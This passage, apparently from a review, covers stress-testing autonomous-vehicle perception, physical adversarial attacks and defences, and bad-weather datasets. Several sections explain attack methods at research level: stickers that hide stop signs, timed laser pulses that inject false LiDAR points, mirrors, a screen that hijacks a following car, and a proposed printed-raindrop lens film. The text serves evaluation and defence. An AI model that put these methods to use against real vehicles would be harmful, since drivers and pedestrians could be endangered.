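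The state s is the situation at a given step, including the positions and speeds of everyone on the road. The disturbance a is the change that the search makes, such as an error in a pedestrian's measured position, and a probability model p(a) specifies how likely each disturbance is. In the transition, the simulator applies the disturbance, runs the driving system for one step and returns the next state. If the simulator hides its state, the list of past disturbances can stand in for it, because replaying them from the same start leads to the same situation. The reward R then scores the step:

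R = 0, if the system has failed

R = log p(a), if the test is still running

R = −α, if the test ends without a failure

The penalty α is large, for example 10,000, so any run that ends in failure scores higher than any run that doesn't. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so an unlikely disturbance lowers the total reward more than a likely one. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the disturbances are independent, the failure with the highest total reward is also the most likely one.

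Suppose sequence A causes a failure through three disturbances, each with a probability of 0.2. Sequence B needs one disturbance with a probability of 0.001 and two with a probability of 0.9 each. The log-probabilities add up to −4.8 for A and −7.1 for B, so the search prefers A, which is about ten times as likely. Koren and colleagues also penalized tests that ended without a failure, with a larger penalty the farther the car was from the pedestrian at the end. Without this penalty, a test in which the car nearly hit the pedestrian would score no better than one in which it stayed far away.

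The study compared two ways of maximising the reward. Monte Carlo tree search builds a branching record of the disturbances it has tried. In each round it follows a promising branch, adds a new disturbance, runs the test to the end and uses the score to update every step along that branch. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a range of disturbances to draw from. After each batch of tests, training shifts that range towards the disturbances that scored well. At a simulated crosswalk, the neural network found collisions that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search, and it needed fewer simulation steps. The driving model was easy to make fail, since it ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road.

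### Simulated rain on real LiDAR recordings

Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied AST to perception in bad weather. They searched for perception errors, whereas earlier versions of AST had searched for crashes. They took 123 clear-weather scenes from nuScenes, each 20 seconds long, and ran the LiDAR data through a detector, a tracker that links detections over time, and a model that predicts where each vehicle will go. Tracking failed if the system lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 m. Prediction failed if all five of the most confident predicted paths ended more than 15 m from the vehicle's true position. Errors that also occurred without rain did not count.

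The disturbances came from LISA, a physics-based simulator that deletes, displaces and adds LiDAR points as rain would. The search controlled the random numbers behind these changes, which determined the points the rain affected at each step. Light rain was 5, 10 or 15 mm per hour, and heavy rain was 20, 30 or 40 mm per hour.

Delecki and colleagues compared AST with two alternatives. The first, random search, used the same rain model and the same number of attempts, up to 2,000 per scene. The second, an attack called Iterative Salience Occlusion (ISO), examines the detector's internal features and deletes the points the detector relies on most, without regard to weather.

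| Method | Failures sought | Scenes in which it found one | Average observations before failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO attack | Tracking or prediction | 69.1% | 5.8 |
| Random search, heavy rain | Tracking or prediction | 25.1% | 12.2 |
| AST, heavy rain | Tracking or prediction | 51.2% | 7.5 |
| Random search, light rain | Tracking or prediction | 22.1% | 13.9 |
| AST, light rain | Tracking or prediction | 31.7% | 8.6 |
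| Random search, light rain | Prediction only | 21.9% | 16.5 |
| AST, light rain | Prediction only | 29.3% | 9.5 |

In heavy rain, AST found failures in twice as many scenes as random search, and in light rain it led by about ten percentage points. These percentages are the share of scenes in which a search found at least one failure within 2,000 attempts, not the failure rate for driving in rain. All the failures in the first five rows were tracking failures, because the system has to track a vehicle before it can predict the vehicle's path.

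In one prediction failure, the test car was waiting at a traffic light when the vehicle to its left pulled away straight ahead. The system predicted this correctly without rain, but with the simulated rain that AST had selected, it predicted that the vehicle would turn right into the test car's lane. Delecki and colleagues warn that this kind of error could make a car brake hard for no reason. A stationary car would only fail to set off, but in moving traffic the same mistake could lead to a rear-end collision.

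A simpler experiment shows the importance of timing. The only disturbance was deleting LiDAR points from one turning vehicle. Each point had a 0.1 probability of being deleted, so every extra deletion made a sequence nine times less likely. AST deleted nothing until the third step, when it deleted 15 points. The system then changed its estimate of the vehicle's heading by almost 180 degrees and predicted that the vehicle would drive off in the opposite direction. ISO deleted 112 points, spread over every step, and the system never detected the vehicle.

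Delecki and colleagues also argue that AST disturbs the data far less than ISO in the full experiment. They report that the affected vehicle lost 8.1 percent of its points under ISO and about 0.04 percent under AST in heavy rain. The 0.04 percent figure is hard to believe because a vehicle covered by 1,000 points would lose less than half a point, in rain that altered 4.1 percent of the whole point cloud. If 0.04 is a fraction printed as a percentage, the true loss is about 4 percent, and AST's disturbance was about half the size of ISO's rather than a two-hundredth.

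AST took 90 minutes per scene on a desktop computer, compared with 60 for random search and 200 for ISO. Running AST on all 123 scenes would therefore take nearly eight days. The test was also open-loop because the scenes were recordings.

### Searching a catalogue of 70 hazards

Later work covers a wider range of conditions. In *Comprehensively Evaluating the Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles Against Hazards*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) built HazGT, a framework based on a catalogue of 70 natural hazards to a car's vision, including heavy rain and raindrops on the lens. They drew the hazards from industry rules and rendered them with the game engines Unity and Unreal.

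Each hazard has adjustable parameters. According to the data files that Bao published under the same title, some parameters are switches, such as whether an animal in the road is carrying goods, and others are sliders, such as humidity, which runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The files sort the hazards into weather, road users, road structure and roadside facilities. For each setting, the researchers counted the objects a detector missed and those it reported that were not there.

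HazGT uses a genetic algorithm to find the worst settings. It renders a group of scenes with different settings, keeps those that cause the most trouble, and mixes and alters their settings to make the next group. According to Bao's files, each search ran 30 rounds of 20 scenes, 600 in total. The searches ran separately for the four categories, so they could miss a failure that requires both heavy rain and an unusual road user.

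Zhang and colleagues judge how thorough a test programme is by how much of the hazard catalogue it has tested. A tester can then see if nobody has tried raindrops on the lens, for example, but the measure cannot reveal a hazard missing from the catalogue. In the experiments, YOLO and Faster R-CNN both had much room for improvement, and ChatGPT4 did slightly worse than YOLO. The researchers also found the search effective at exposing the detectors' errors.

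Other searches test more of the driving task than perception alone. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) tested Bayesian optimisation as a way to find several separate critical zones within the ODD of an example driving function. The method fits a statistical model to the results so far, then picks the next test where the model predicts trouble or its predictions are very uncertain.

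*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) used about 800 scenes from simulated drives by the Interfuser system. The drives covered four towns and eight weather conditions, from clear skies to heavy rain, with light from noon to sunset. The search started from these scenes and used them to constrain the new ones it created, which helps it avoid situations that would never arise.

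### Realistic, avoidable and varied failures

A search looks for whatever earns a high reward, even if the result is useless to an engineer. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) ran AST on two simulated cars approaching a crosswalk with two pedestrians. In all 25 failures it returned, a pedestrian came too close to a car that had already stopped, so no change to the driving software could have prevented them.

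Corso and colleagues tried two remedies. In a test with one car and one pedestrian, they rewarded only collisions in which the car broke the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal definition of safe distances and proper reactions. In most of the resulting collisions, the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the test. For the scene with two cars, they added a bonus for failures unlike those already found. Of the 25 resulting failures, four involved the first car braking too little for a pedestrian, six involved the second car coming too close to the first, and the other 15 were still caused by the pedestrians.

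*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) automatically checks whether failures are valid. In its first search, a computer-controlled car in a highway simulation tries to make the test car crash, but a collision counts only if the attacking car left a safe distance before cutting in or braking. A second search then varies the starting positions and speeds. Together, the two searches found 60 to 70 percent more valid failures than the first search alone. The researchers sorted about 200 distinct failures for each driving model into about 12 patterns.

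The validity check depends heavily on its assumptions. Humeniuk and colleagues assume a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and equal braking by both cars. If both are travelling at 90 km/h, their formula allows the attacker to cut in 10 m ahead. With a reaction time of one second, the formula would require 30 m, and some of the failures counted as valid would become invalid. The experiment varied traffic but not weather. Fog would raise the same difficulty, because a car that detects others late needs more room.

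Methods that look for a single best answer tend to find the same failure repeatedly. To avoid this, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) proposed sampling the whole range of likely failures in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. They train a diffusion model, the type of network that generates images from noise, to generate disturbances. In each round, the model produces a batch of disturbances, the simulator measures how close each one brings the system to failure, and they retrain the model on the most dangerous ones.

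*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods on a commercial self-driving truck system. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The typical error along the road was 1 m plus 2 percent of the distance, so 2 m for a vehicle 50 m ahead. The errors did not model bad weather, which can also cause position errors.

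In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never crashed. Once trained, AST caused a collision in 94.6 percent of 300 runs, while the diffusion method caused one in nine of 300. But AST's collisions mostly followed one pattern and required errors that were much less likely under the noise model. The diffusion method's nine collisions may therefore be more useful, because they were more varied and involved errors about as likely as those in the random runs.

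Warner and colleagues classed four of the nine collisions as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. But on average, the braking required passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, so braking earlier might have prevented some of these collisions.

The likelihood term is the main safeguard against unrealistic disturbances, and it is only as reliable as its probability model. Warner and colleagues based their model on a limit that a sensor should meet, not on measurements of a real sensor. *How Do We Fail?* derived the likelihood from the way rain scatters laser light, so it accounts for how plausible a pattern of lost points is in such rain, but not how often such rain falls. *DeepQTest* (2023) used real-world weather data in its search, which can help rule out combinations that never occur.

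AST usually assumes that disturbances are independent from one moment to the next, which causes another problem. The assumption is reasonable for raindrops, which hit different laser pulses in each sweep, but water on a lens can distort every image for minutes. If the model treats these errors as independent, it assigns an extremely low probability to a long run of similar ones, so the search may avoid failures that are common on wet roads.

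The simulator also limits the search. *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025) notes that complex glare is hard to reproduce fully in CARLA, and assigns tests where glare may matter to a rig that includes real hardware. A search confined to CARLA could miss failures caused by glare or find ones that occur only in the simulator. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies of rare and dangerous driving situations and lists unrealistic scenarios and the gap between simulated and real data among the recurring limitations.

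### When a search finds nothing

A search may miss failures because it uses the wrong method. In *How Do We Fail?*, the search method ISO found no prediction failures, although random search found them in more than a fifth of the scenes. ISO hid vehicles so thoroughly that the system had no tracks from which to make a prediction.

Small choices in the set-up can have the same effect. Warner and colleagues tried several learning rates, which control how much each round of training changes the network. AST caused collisions in 96 percent of its training runs at a rate of 0.0003, but in 3 percent at 0.001 or 0.00005 on the same truck software. A team that had tried only the latter two rates could have concluded that the truck was much harder to crash.

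In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri, Stocco and colleagues (2025) looked for near misses in simulated drives that the software had passed. They restarted each drive shortly before the near miss and changed the nearest road user's steering or vehicle model. Across 34,416 simulations, this exposed up to 6.7 percent additional failures, and more than twice as many as restarting at random moments. Some of these collisions may be unrealistic, because the new steering angle could take any value that the simulator accepts.

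One advantage of random testing over a directed search is that it lets the tester estimate an upper limit on the collision rate. If 2,000 independent runs produce no collision, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 0.15 percent, provided that the simulated conditions match those on the road. A directed search chooses each test based on the results of earlier ones, so 2,000 tests without a failure don't justify the same estimate.

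## Experiments with deliberate attacks, in clear and bad weather

An attack designed on a computer still has to work on a real car, often against software the attacker has never seen. Most experiments test only the model, and the largest test on production cars found much lower success rates than they did.

### Patches, camouflage, false echoes, mirrors and light

Stickers and posters are the most common tools in this research. In a hiding attack, a pattern on a real object, such as a stop sign, makes the car's model miss the object. In an appearing attack, a poster makes the model detect a sign where there is none. The attacker needs access to the sign or the roadside, and a model on which to design the pattern. This can be a copy of the car's model or, in a transfer attack, a different model.

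Camouflage covers a whole object, so part of the pattern is visible from every side. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a camouflage designed against models that combine images from six cameras into a single overhead map of the surroundings. The pattern is designed to disturb this internal map rather than the final detections, because many different models build such a map. Lyu and colleagues printed the camouflage, stuck it to a full-size Audi and recorded 150 views. Three models not used in the design missed the car, on average, in 51 percent of the cases where they had detected it with normal paint. With an older camouflage, the figure was about 36 percent. The experiment tested only detection, and no self-driving car had to react to the Audi. An attacker would also need control of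 the vehicle being camouflaged, and each camouflage fits only one body shape.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, replaced the print with a screen on the back of a vehicle that drives ahead of the victim. The screen changes its pattern in response to the victim's steering, to lead the car to a different destination. In closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator, the attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes against each of two driving models that rely mainly on a front camera. The attacker needs a second vehicle and the victim's driving model or a similar one.

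An attacker can add false points to a LiDAR's point cloud by sending timed laser pulses to the sensor. A pulse that arrives 200 nanoseconds after the sensor fires looks like an echo from 30 m away. The attacker needs equipment aimed at the sensor and knowledge of its timing, but not necessarily a copy of the perception model. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, notes that attackers can inject only a limited number of points within a narrow angle, and that newer LiDARs include countermeasures.

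An attacker can use a mirror without electronics or knowledge of the model. The mirror deflects the laser pulse, so the LiDAR may record nothing where the mirror stands. If the pulse hits something else and returns by the same path, the LiDAR places that object behind the mirror, at a distance equal to the full path from the LiDAR to the mirror to the object. The attacker only has to place the mirror at a suitable angle, but the angle changes as the car moves.

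Attackers can use light to interfere with a camera without leaving anything behind. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which lasers disrupted the recognition of traffic lights, and projected images slowed a detector so much that its results came late. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the camera or the surface it is viewing, and strong daylight can wash out a projected image.

### Stickers on signs, tested on four production cars

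Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested hiding attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They list five models, from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but don't reveal which four they used. Each car reads signs with a camera and displays them to the driver. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limit signs, giving five pairs of car and sign. One car recognised both.

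The researchers recreated three published attacks, known as RP2, SIB and FTE, and designed each on two research models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They tested the resulting six attacks on five pairs of car and sign, running each of the 30 combinations three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit at the moment of passing, since these cars show a new limit only once it applies.

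| Attack | Transfer success reported in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The other 28 combinations had no effect in any run. The two that worked each succeeded in all three runs, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car. The same two methods failed against that car's speed-limit recognition. The published success rates were a poor guide to which attack would work on which car. FTE had the highest published rate, including a success on an unnamed commercial car, but it never worked in these tests. RP2 had the lowest, but one of its patterns hid the stop sign every time.

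The two averages measure slightly different things, because the original papers mostly counted single images or short stretches of the approach, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the published descriptions because none of the original teams had released its code. The rebuilt versions performed about as well as the originals, or better, on the models used in the original papers.

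An attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight, so some of the 28 combinations may work occasionally. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. Their estimate counts every vehicle sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands, so the true share is probably smaller.

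### Why a sign is hard to hide and easy to fake

The way cars remember signs may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars remembered the sign in every run, even after a minute. Ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within three seconds. The three cars kept the sign's type and position until they had passed it, however long that took. The researchers call this spatial memorisation.

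To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. To fake a sign, it has to succeed only once. Suppose there are m such moments, and that success at one does not depend on success at another. If p is the chance of hiding the sign at each moment and q is the chance of faking one, then

chance that the sign stays hidden = p^m

chance that a false sign appears = 1 − (1 − q)^m

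If an attack has a 90 percent chance of hiding a sign at each of 20 moments during an approach, the sign stays hidden throughout in 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, of approaches. If another attack has only a 10 percent chance of making a false sign appear at each moment, the false sign appears at least once in 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, of approaches. The hiding attack is nine times as effective as the appearing attack on single images, but only about one-seventh as effective on the whole car.

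The number of moments is the time during which the car is close enough to recognise the sign, divided by the time it needs to memorise one. A car at 30 mph covers 30 m in about 2.2 seconds, so 20 moments would mean memorising a sign in 0.11 seconds. The experiments showed only that one second is enough. If the car needs the full second, there are about two moments, and the 90 percent attack hides the sign in 79 percent of approaches. If it needs 0.05 seconds, there are about 45 moments, and the attack succeeds in less than 1 percent of approaches.

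Successive images of a sign are also very similar, so an attack that fails in one is likely to fail in the next. If the outcome were the same at every moment, the rates would stay at 90 and 10 percent. The rates for a real car are probably between these and the rates for independent moments.

A car at 5 mph has six times as many chances to recognise a sign as a car at 30 mph, so according to the researchers' formula, hiding a sign was harder in the slow tests than it would be on the road.

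Wang and colleagues applied the formula to the last 30 m of an approach, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorisation times from 0.05 to 1 second. RP2 hid a stop sign from the model it was designed on in 57 percent of images, but the formula gave it a success rate of 6.6 percent for whole approaches. RP2 nearly always worked beyond 20 m but only 10 percent of the time between 5 and 10 m, and one weak stretch is enough for the car to recognise the sign. SIB's success rate was still 45 percent because it had no stretch that weak. In the NIST simulations, recognition of altered stop signs also rose and fell with distance.

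SIB also includes an appearing attack, which makes a false stop sign appear. On models other than the one used to design the attack, the formula gave 64 percent for making a false sign appear and 12 percent for hiding a real one. Wang and colleagues did not try appearing attacks on the four cars, so the 64 percent figure still needs to be tested on the road.

Memorisation cannot fully explain the results on the cars, because the only car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the only car the attacks fooled had it. Wang and colleagues call memorisation one potential major factor and suggest that carmakers may also tune their systems differently for different signs.

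### Where an error is lost or amplified before it reaches the brakes

Sign memory is one of several steps between a wrong detection and a wrong manoeuvre. For each attack in their review, Zhang, Luo and colleagues drew a graph of these steps and the conditions under which an error passes from one to the next. In their worked example, an attacker sends laser pulses to a car's LiDAR to create a false vehicle ahead of it.

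Sensor fusion, the first step, can remove the error. The camera still shows an empty road, so the system keeps the false vehicle only if it gives the LiDAR more weight than the camera. A false vehicle directly in front of the car would trigger hard braking at once, but attackers find it difficult to create one within 5 m of a modern LiDAR.

A false vehicle farther away can also make the car brake hard, through the tracking and prediction stages. If the attack works in only some frames, the tracker can fill the gaps and produce a steady object. The prediction stage then projects the object's movement into the future. If the car is travelling at 15 m per second and the false vehicle appears 40 m ahead, moving at 5 m per second in the same direction, the gap seems to close by 10 m every second. The planner therefore calculates a collision in four seconds and may brake hard. The attack works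 only if the false object moves convincingly over many frames. It also depends on the scene, because a false vehicle in a lane that the car doesn't intend to use may have no effect.

The graphs are based on expert judgement. Two specialists drew each one separately and then resolved their disagreements, using coarse grades such as low, medium and high. A graph can therefore show where an attack might fail, but not how often it would.

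Experiments with trackers support the idea that the effect depends on the later stages. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed clothing patterns that hide pedestrians from roadside cameras and tested them with four trackers. With DeepSORT, which links detections from one frame to the next, the longest run of frames in which the system lost the pedestrian grew from 10 to 74. With QDTrack, which makes more use of earlier frames, that run stayed at 13. With SiamRPN++, which follows a person's appearance without relying on a detector, it rose only from 6 to 8. A hiding attack thus has the greatest effect on a system that needs a fresh detection in every frame.

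### Does bad weather help the attacker?

Rain or fog may blur an adversarial pattern until it no longer works, but may also make the object itself harder to detect, so that a weaker attack is enough to hide it. A plain attack success rate cannot separate these two effects, because it also counts objects that the model would have missed without any attack.

An attack's success rate can be misleading when it includes targets the detector would have missed anyway. In one test, Huang and colleagues ran several published patterns against a detector that combines images over time. An older pattern called T-SEA had a success rate of 36.2 percent but practically no effect, because the detector missed 36.0 percent of the targets with no pattern at all.

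For their main weather test, the researchers simulated pedestrians 8 to 12 m from a camera pointing steeply downwards. They report the highest success rates, up to 79 percent, in foggy rain and at night. They also report how often the detector missed pedestrians without an attack, but do not subtract these misses from the success rates. The table subtracts them, using the mean of the five patterns. Its last column shows what share of the pedestrians the detector would otherwise have found were hidden by the pattern. This calculation assumes that anyone missed in plain clothes would also be missed in patterned ones.

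| Simulated conditions | Missed in plain clothes | Missed in patterned clothes | Difference, in percentage points | Hidden, out of those otherwise found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 5.6% | 36.8% | 31 | 33% |
| Clear night | 30.6% | 70.2% | 40 | 57% |
| Heavy rain | 6.9% | 32.5% | 26 | 27% |
| Fog | 26.4% | 67.5% | 41 | 56% |
| Foggy rain | 13.9% | 65.2% | 51 | 60% |

The uncorrected rate at night is 33 points higher than on a sunny day, but darkness alone accounts for 25 of those points. In foggy rain, most of the increase remains after subtracting the effect of the weather alone. The last column shows that in both conditions the patterns hid a clearly larger share of the pedestrians who were still detectable. Heavy rain made the patterns slightly weaker. These figures may not carry over to cars, because a roadside camera looks down at pedestrians from a much steeper angle than a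 car's camera does.

Heavy rain also weakened the hijacking attack. Sun and colleagues tested it on one simulated route in 14 combinations of weather and light, and in 11 the victim followed the attacker's route to the end. Two of the three failures came in heavy rain, at noon and at sunset, when water and streaks of rain blurred the pattern on the screen. The third came under a cloudy sunset sky, when sunlight reflecting off the back of the attacker's vehicle changed the pattern's colours. A pattern that steers a car has to convey a particular direction, so it may need more fine detail than one that only hides a person.

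The weather test did not include runs without the attack, so a victim vehicle that went off course because of the rain would count as a failed hijack, and one that would have followed the vehicle ahead anyway would count as a success. The test shows that heavy rain can defeat the attack, but it used only one route, which is too few to estimate reliably how often this happens.

### A test with random patterns

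*ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation system that renders an attack pattern as part of the scene, with the same light, rain and fog as everything else. Many earlier tests pasted the pattern onto the finished image, where it could shift between frames and did not respond properly to the lighting. ALLUDE offers nine settings: clear skies at noon, dusk and night, and three strengths each of rain and fog. The researchers report average precision instead of attack success, because calculating a success rate requires assuming that the detector would have found every object without the attack.

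The researchers covered a simulated Audi with three published camouflages, one of their own, and a random pattern, and viewed it with a fixed camera. The table gives the average precision with which a detector called DETR found the car, on a scale from 0 (never detected) to 1 (reliably detected).

| Surface of the car | Clear noon | Night | Heavy rain | Medium fog | Heavy fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
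| Normal paint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random pattern | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| CAMOU | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FCA | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ALLUDE's own | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At night and in heavy rain, CAMOU and FCA hid the car completely, but the random pattern hid it almost as well. In heavy fog, the random pattern hid the car while CAMOU failed. Comparing an attack only with normal paint would therefore credit its design with an effect that almost any unusual paintwork might have. Neither AdvSerial's weather test nor the hijacking study's included a random pattern, so part of those attacks' effect in bad weather may also be unrelated to their design.

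According to the paper's abstract, diverse weather and moving cameras reduced the success of every attack, but its results support this only for moving cameras. Every camouflage was at least as effective in bad weather as at clear noon. When the camera circled or flew over the car, detection still had an average precision of 0.49 to 0.59 even against RAUCA. An attack that works from one position can therefore fail as the car approaches, which agrees with the results on stop signs.

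A second experiment varied the object, the camera's movement, the weather, the attack method and the detector. From 5,400 possible combinations, Phute and colleagues chose 100 and excluded 14 in which the detector missed the object even without an attack. The attack succeeded in 40 of the other 86. The type of object mattered most. The attack worked on all eight traffic lights but on only three of ten stop signs and one of ten pedestrians. Weather had no statistically significant effect, but the researchers tested each pattern in the weather they had designed it for, which an attacker who leaves a sticker on a sign for weeks cannot do. With only about ten tests for each kind of weather, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

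### Attacks that look like raindrops

An attacker could also imitate wet weather by covering a camera lens with a transparent film printed with drops. The printed drops would blur small, round parts of the image, as real drops do. The attacker would search for the drop positions that cause the most errors, much as Delecki and colleagues searched for the LiDAR points that rain should remove. Someone looking at the car might mistake the film for a wet lens.

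Such an attack requires access to the camera, which makes it harder to carry out than putting a sticker on a sign. Real drops already degrade the image, so a fair test would compare drops in the chosen positions with the same number in random places. Real and printed drops affect the car in much the same way at first. A system that detects a wet lens might also detect printed drops, but a wiper would clear only the real ones.

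### What defences cost when there is no attack

Spatial memorisation can make a modest defence much more useful. If a filter lowers the chance of hiding a sign from 90 to 80 percent at each of 20 independent moments, the chance of hiding it for the whole approach falls from 12 to about 1 percent. False signs are harder to prevent. Halving their chance from 10 to 5 percent at each moment lowers the chance of at least one appearing during the approach only from 88 to 64 percent. Cars rarely have an attacker nearby, so a defence that worsens perception in normal driving could do more harm than good.

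*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares defences for OpenPilot, Comma.ai's driver-assistance system, whose model estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. The researchers altered the pixels showing that vehicle in recorded video, so the attacks were digital and the tests open-loop. The strongest attack, Auto-PGD, which adjusts the pixels over many steps, changed the estimated distance by an average of 34 m when the vehicle was within 20 m.

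The researchers do not report OpenPilot's accuracy on unaltered video after each defence, but their tests with random noise can serve as a substitute. The noise hardly affected the undefended model, so any large error in those tests after a defence probably comes from the defence itself. A negative error means that the vehicle ahead is estimated to be closer than in the undefended model's estimate on unaltered video.

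| Defence | Error under Auto-PGD, vehicle within 20 m | Error under noise, within 20 m | Error under noise, 60–80 m | Extra time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 m | 0.3 m | 0.1 m | none |
| Median blur | 25.6 m | 0.0 m | −1.9 m | about 20 ms |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.0 m | 4.5 m | −24.2 m | about 20 ms |
| Training on a mix of attacks | 5.8 m | 0.3 m | −43.0 m | none |
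| Image repair with a diffusion model | 5.0 m | −1.1 m | −5.3 m | 1–2 seconds |

Random changes to the image removed most of the attack's effect, but at close range they caused almost as large an error when the image contained noise but no attack. At long range, the changes made a vehicle 70 m away seem about 46 m away, which could make a car brake for no reason. The diffusion model, which rebuilds a clean image from the altered one, had smaller side effects but is far too slow, since a car travelling at 100 km/h covers at least 28 m before the repaired image is ready.

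Adversarial training, which uses a mix of attacks, looks best apart from the 43 m error at long range under harmless noise. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training improved close-range estimates and worsened distant ones. But at that same long range, the model's average error was less than 1.5 m under each of the three stronger attacks. Harmless noise seems unlikely to cause an error about 30 times larger, so the 43 m figure may be a mistake or the result of a few extreme frames.

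Training against the wrong attack can also make a model worse. On stop signs, a single-step attack lowered the mAP of an undefended YOLOv8 detector to 73 percent. After training on RP2 patterns, the detector scored 41 percent against the same attack. Contrastive learning, which teaches a model to treat altered versions of an image as the same, kept the mAP on clean stop-sign images above 99 percent but gave only modest protection.

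Sun and colleagues tried a faster filter against their hijacking attack. It smooths areas where brightness changes unusually abruptly, which is typical of attack patterns, and takes about 11 milliseconds per image. With the filter, the number of successful hijacks fell from 13 to 9 out of 14 routes. In four of the five failed attacks, though, the victim had already followed at least 98 percent of the attacker's route. The filter used a blur width of 0.2, which at the scale of a pixel leaves an image almost unchanged. A stronger filter might stop more attacks, but it would also remove more detail from ordinary scenes. The comparison covered only drives under attack, so it did not measure how even the mild filter affects normal driving.

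Lyu and colleagues retrained eight models on 500 simulated images of their camouflaged car. Before retraining, the main model had an average precision of 0.62 for a normally painted car and 0.19 for the camouflaged one. Retraining raised the camouflaged score to 0.62. A smaller version improved from 0.29 to 0.48 on the camouflaged car, still below its 0.72 for normal paint. One segmentation model scored 0.61 on the camouflaged car after retraining, higher than its 0.51 on the normal car before. This suggests part of the gain came from extra training on simulated scenes rather than resistance to the attack.

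The retrained models were scored only on the camouflaged car, so the results don't show whether retraining made them worse at detecting ordinary cars. The models were also tested on the same camouflage they had trained on. A defence must also withstand an attacker who obtains the retrained model and designs a new pattern against it.

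## Tests in real weather and in rain made on test tracks

Artificial fog is a useful test only if models that do well in it also do well in real fog. Researchers can check this with recordings from drives in bad weather. They can also make rain and fog on test tracks and in halls, where they can measure and repeat the conditions.

### How researchers record and label bad weather

*ACDC* (2021) presents the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, which contains 8,012 camera images of streets. Half show fog, rain, snow or night, with about 1,000 images of each. The other half show the same places in normal conditions, roughly matched by GPS position.

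Annotators label each bad-weather image in two stages. They first label whatever they can recognise in it, then use the matching clear image of the same place to fill in parts that the weather had hidden, such as a dark patch that turns out to be road. The clear image is little help with moving cars and pedestrians, which have gone by the time of the second drive. A separate mask marks areas of uncertain content, so a tester can distinguish errors in visible parts of the scene from errors in parts that nobody could make out. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,000 hours for the 4,006 bad-weather images.

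Each ACDC recording has only one adverse condition, so the collection cannot be used to test perception in rain at night. *BTSeg* (2023), a study of segmentation in bad weather, also uses a test set called ACG that includes such combinations. ACG contains 121 images with fog, 225 with rain, 276 with snow and 300 taken at night, all selected from four existing collections. Kenk and Hassaballah released DAWN, a collection for testing vehicle detection in bad weather, in 2020.

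*K-Radar* (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2022) describes 35,000 frames recorded with radar, LiDAR and cameras, mostly in two parts of South Korea. Annotators drew 93,300 three-dimensional boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists up to 120 m ahead. They drew the boxes on the LiDAR point clouds because people find it hard to recognise objects in radar data. Where bad weather had removed an object from the point cloud, they used an overhead view of the radar data to help.

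This method could make sensors look better in bad weather than they are. If the LiDAR missed an object and the annotators overlooked it in the radar view, the object has no label, so a model loses no points for missing it. This would affect distant objects in heavy snow the most. Missing labels may be one reason some models scored higher on K-Radar's bad-weather recordings than on its clear ones.

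The number of frames also overstates the variety. *Exploring Domain Shift on Radar-Based 3D Object Detection Amidst Diverse Environmental Conditions* reports that the frames come from 58 recordings in seven types of weather, an average of about eight per type. Successive frames show almost the same scene, so a few quiet roads in the fog recordings could raise the overall score for fog.

### Why the worst weather is scarce

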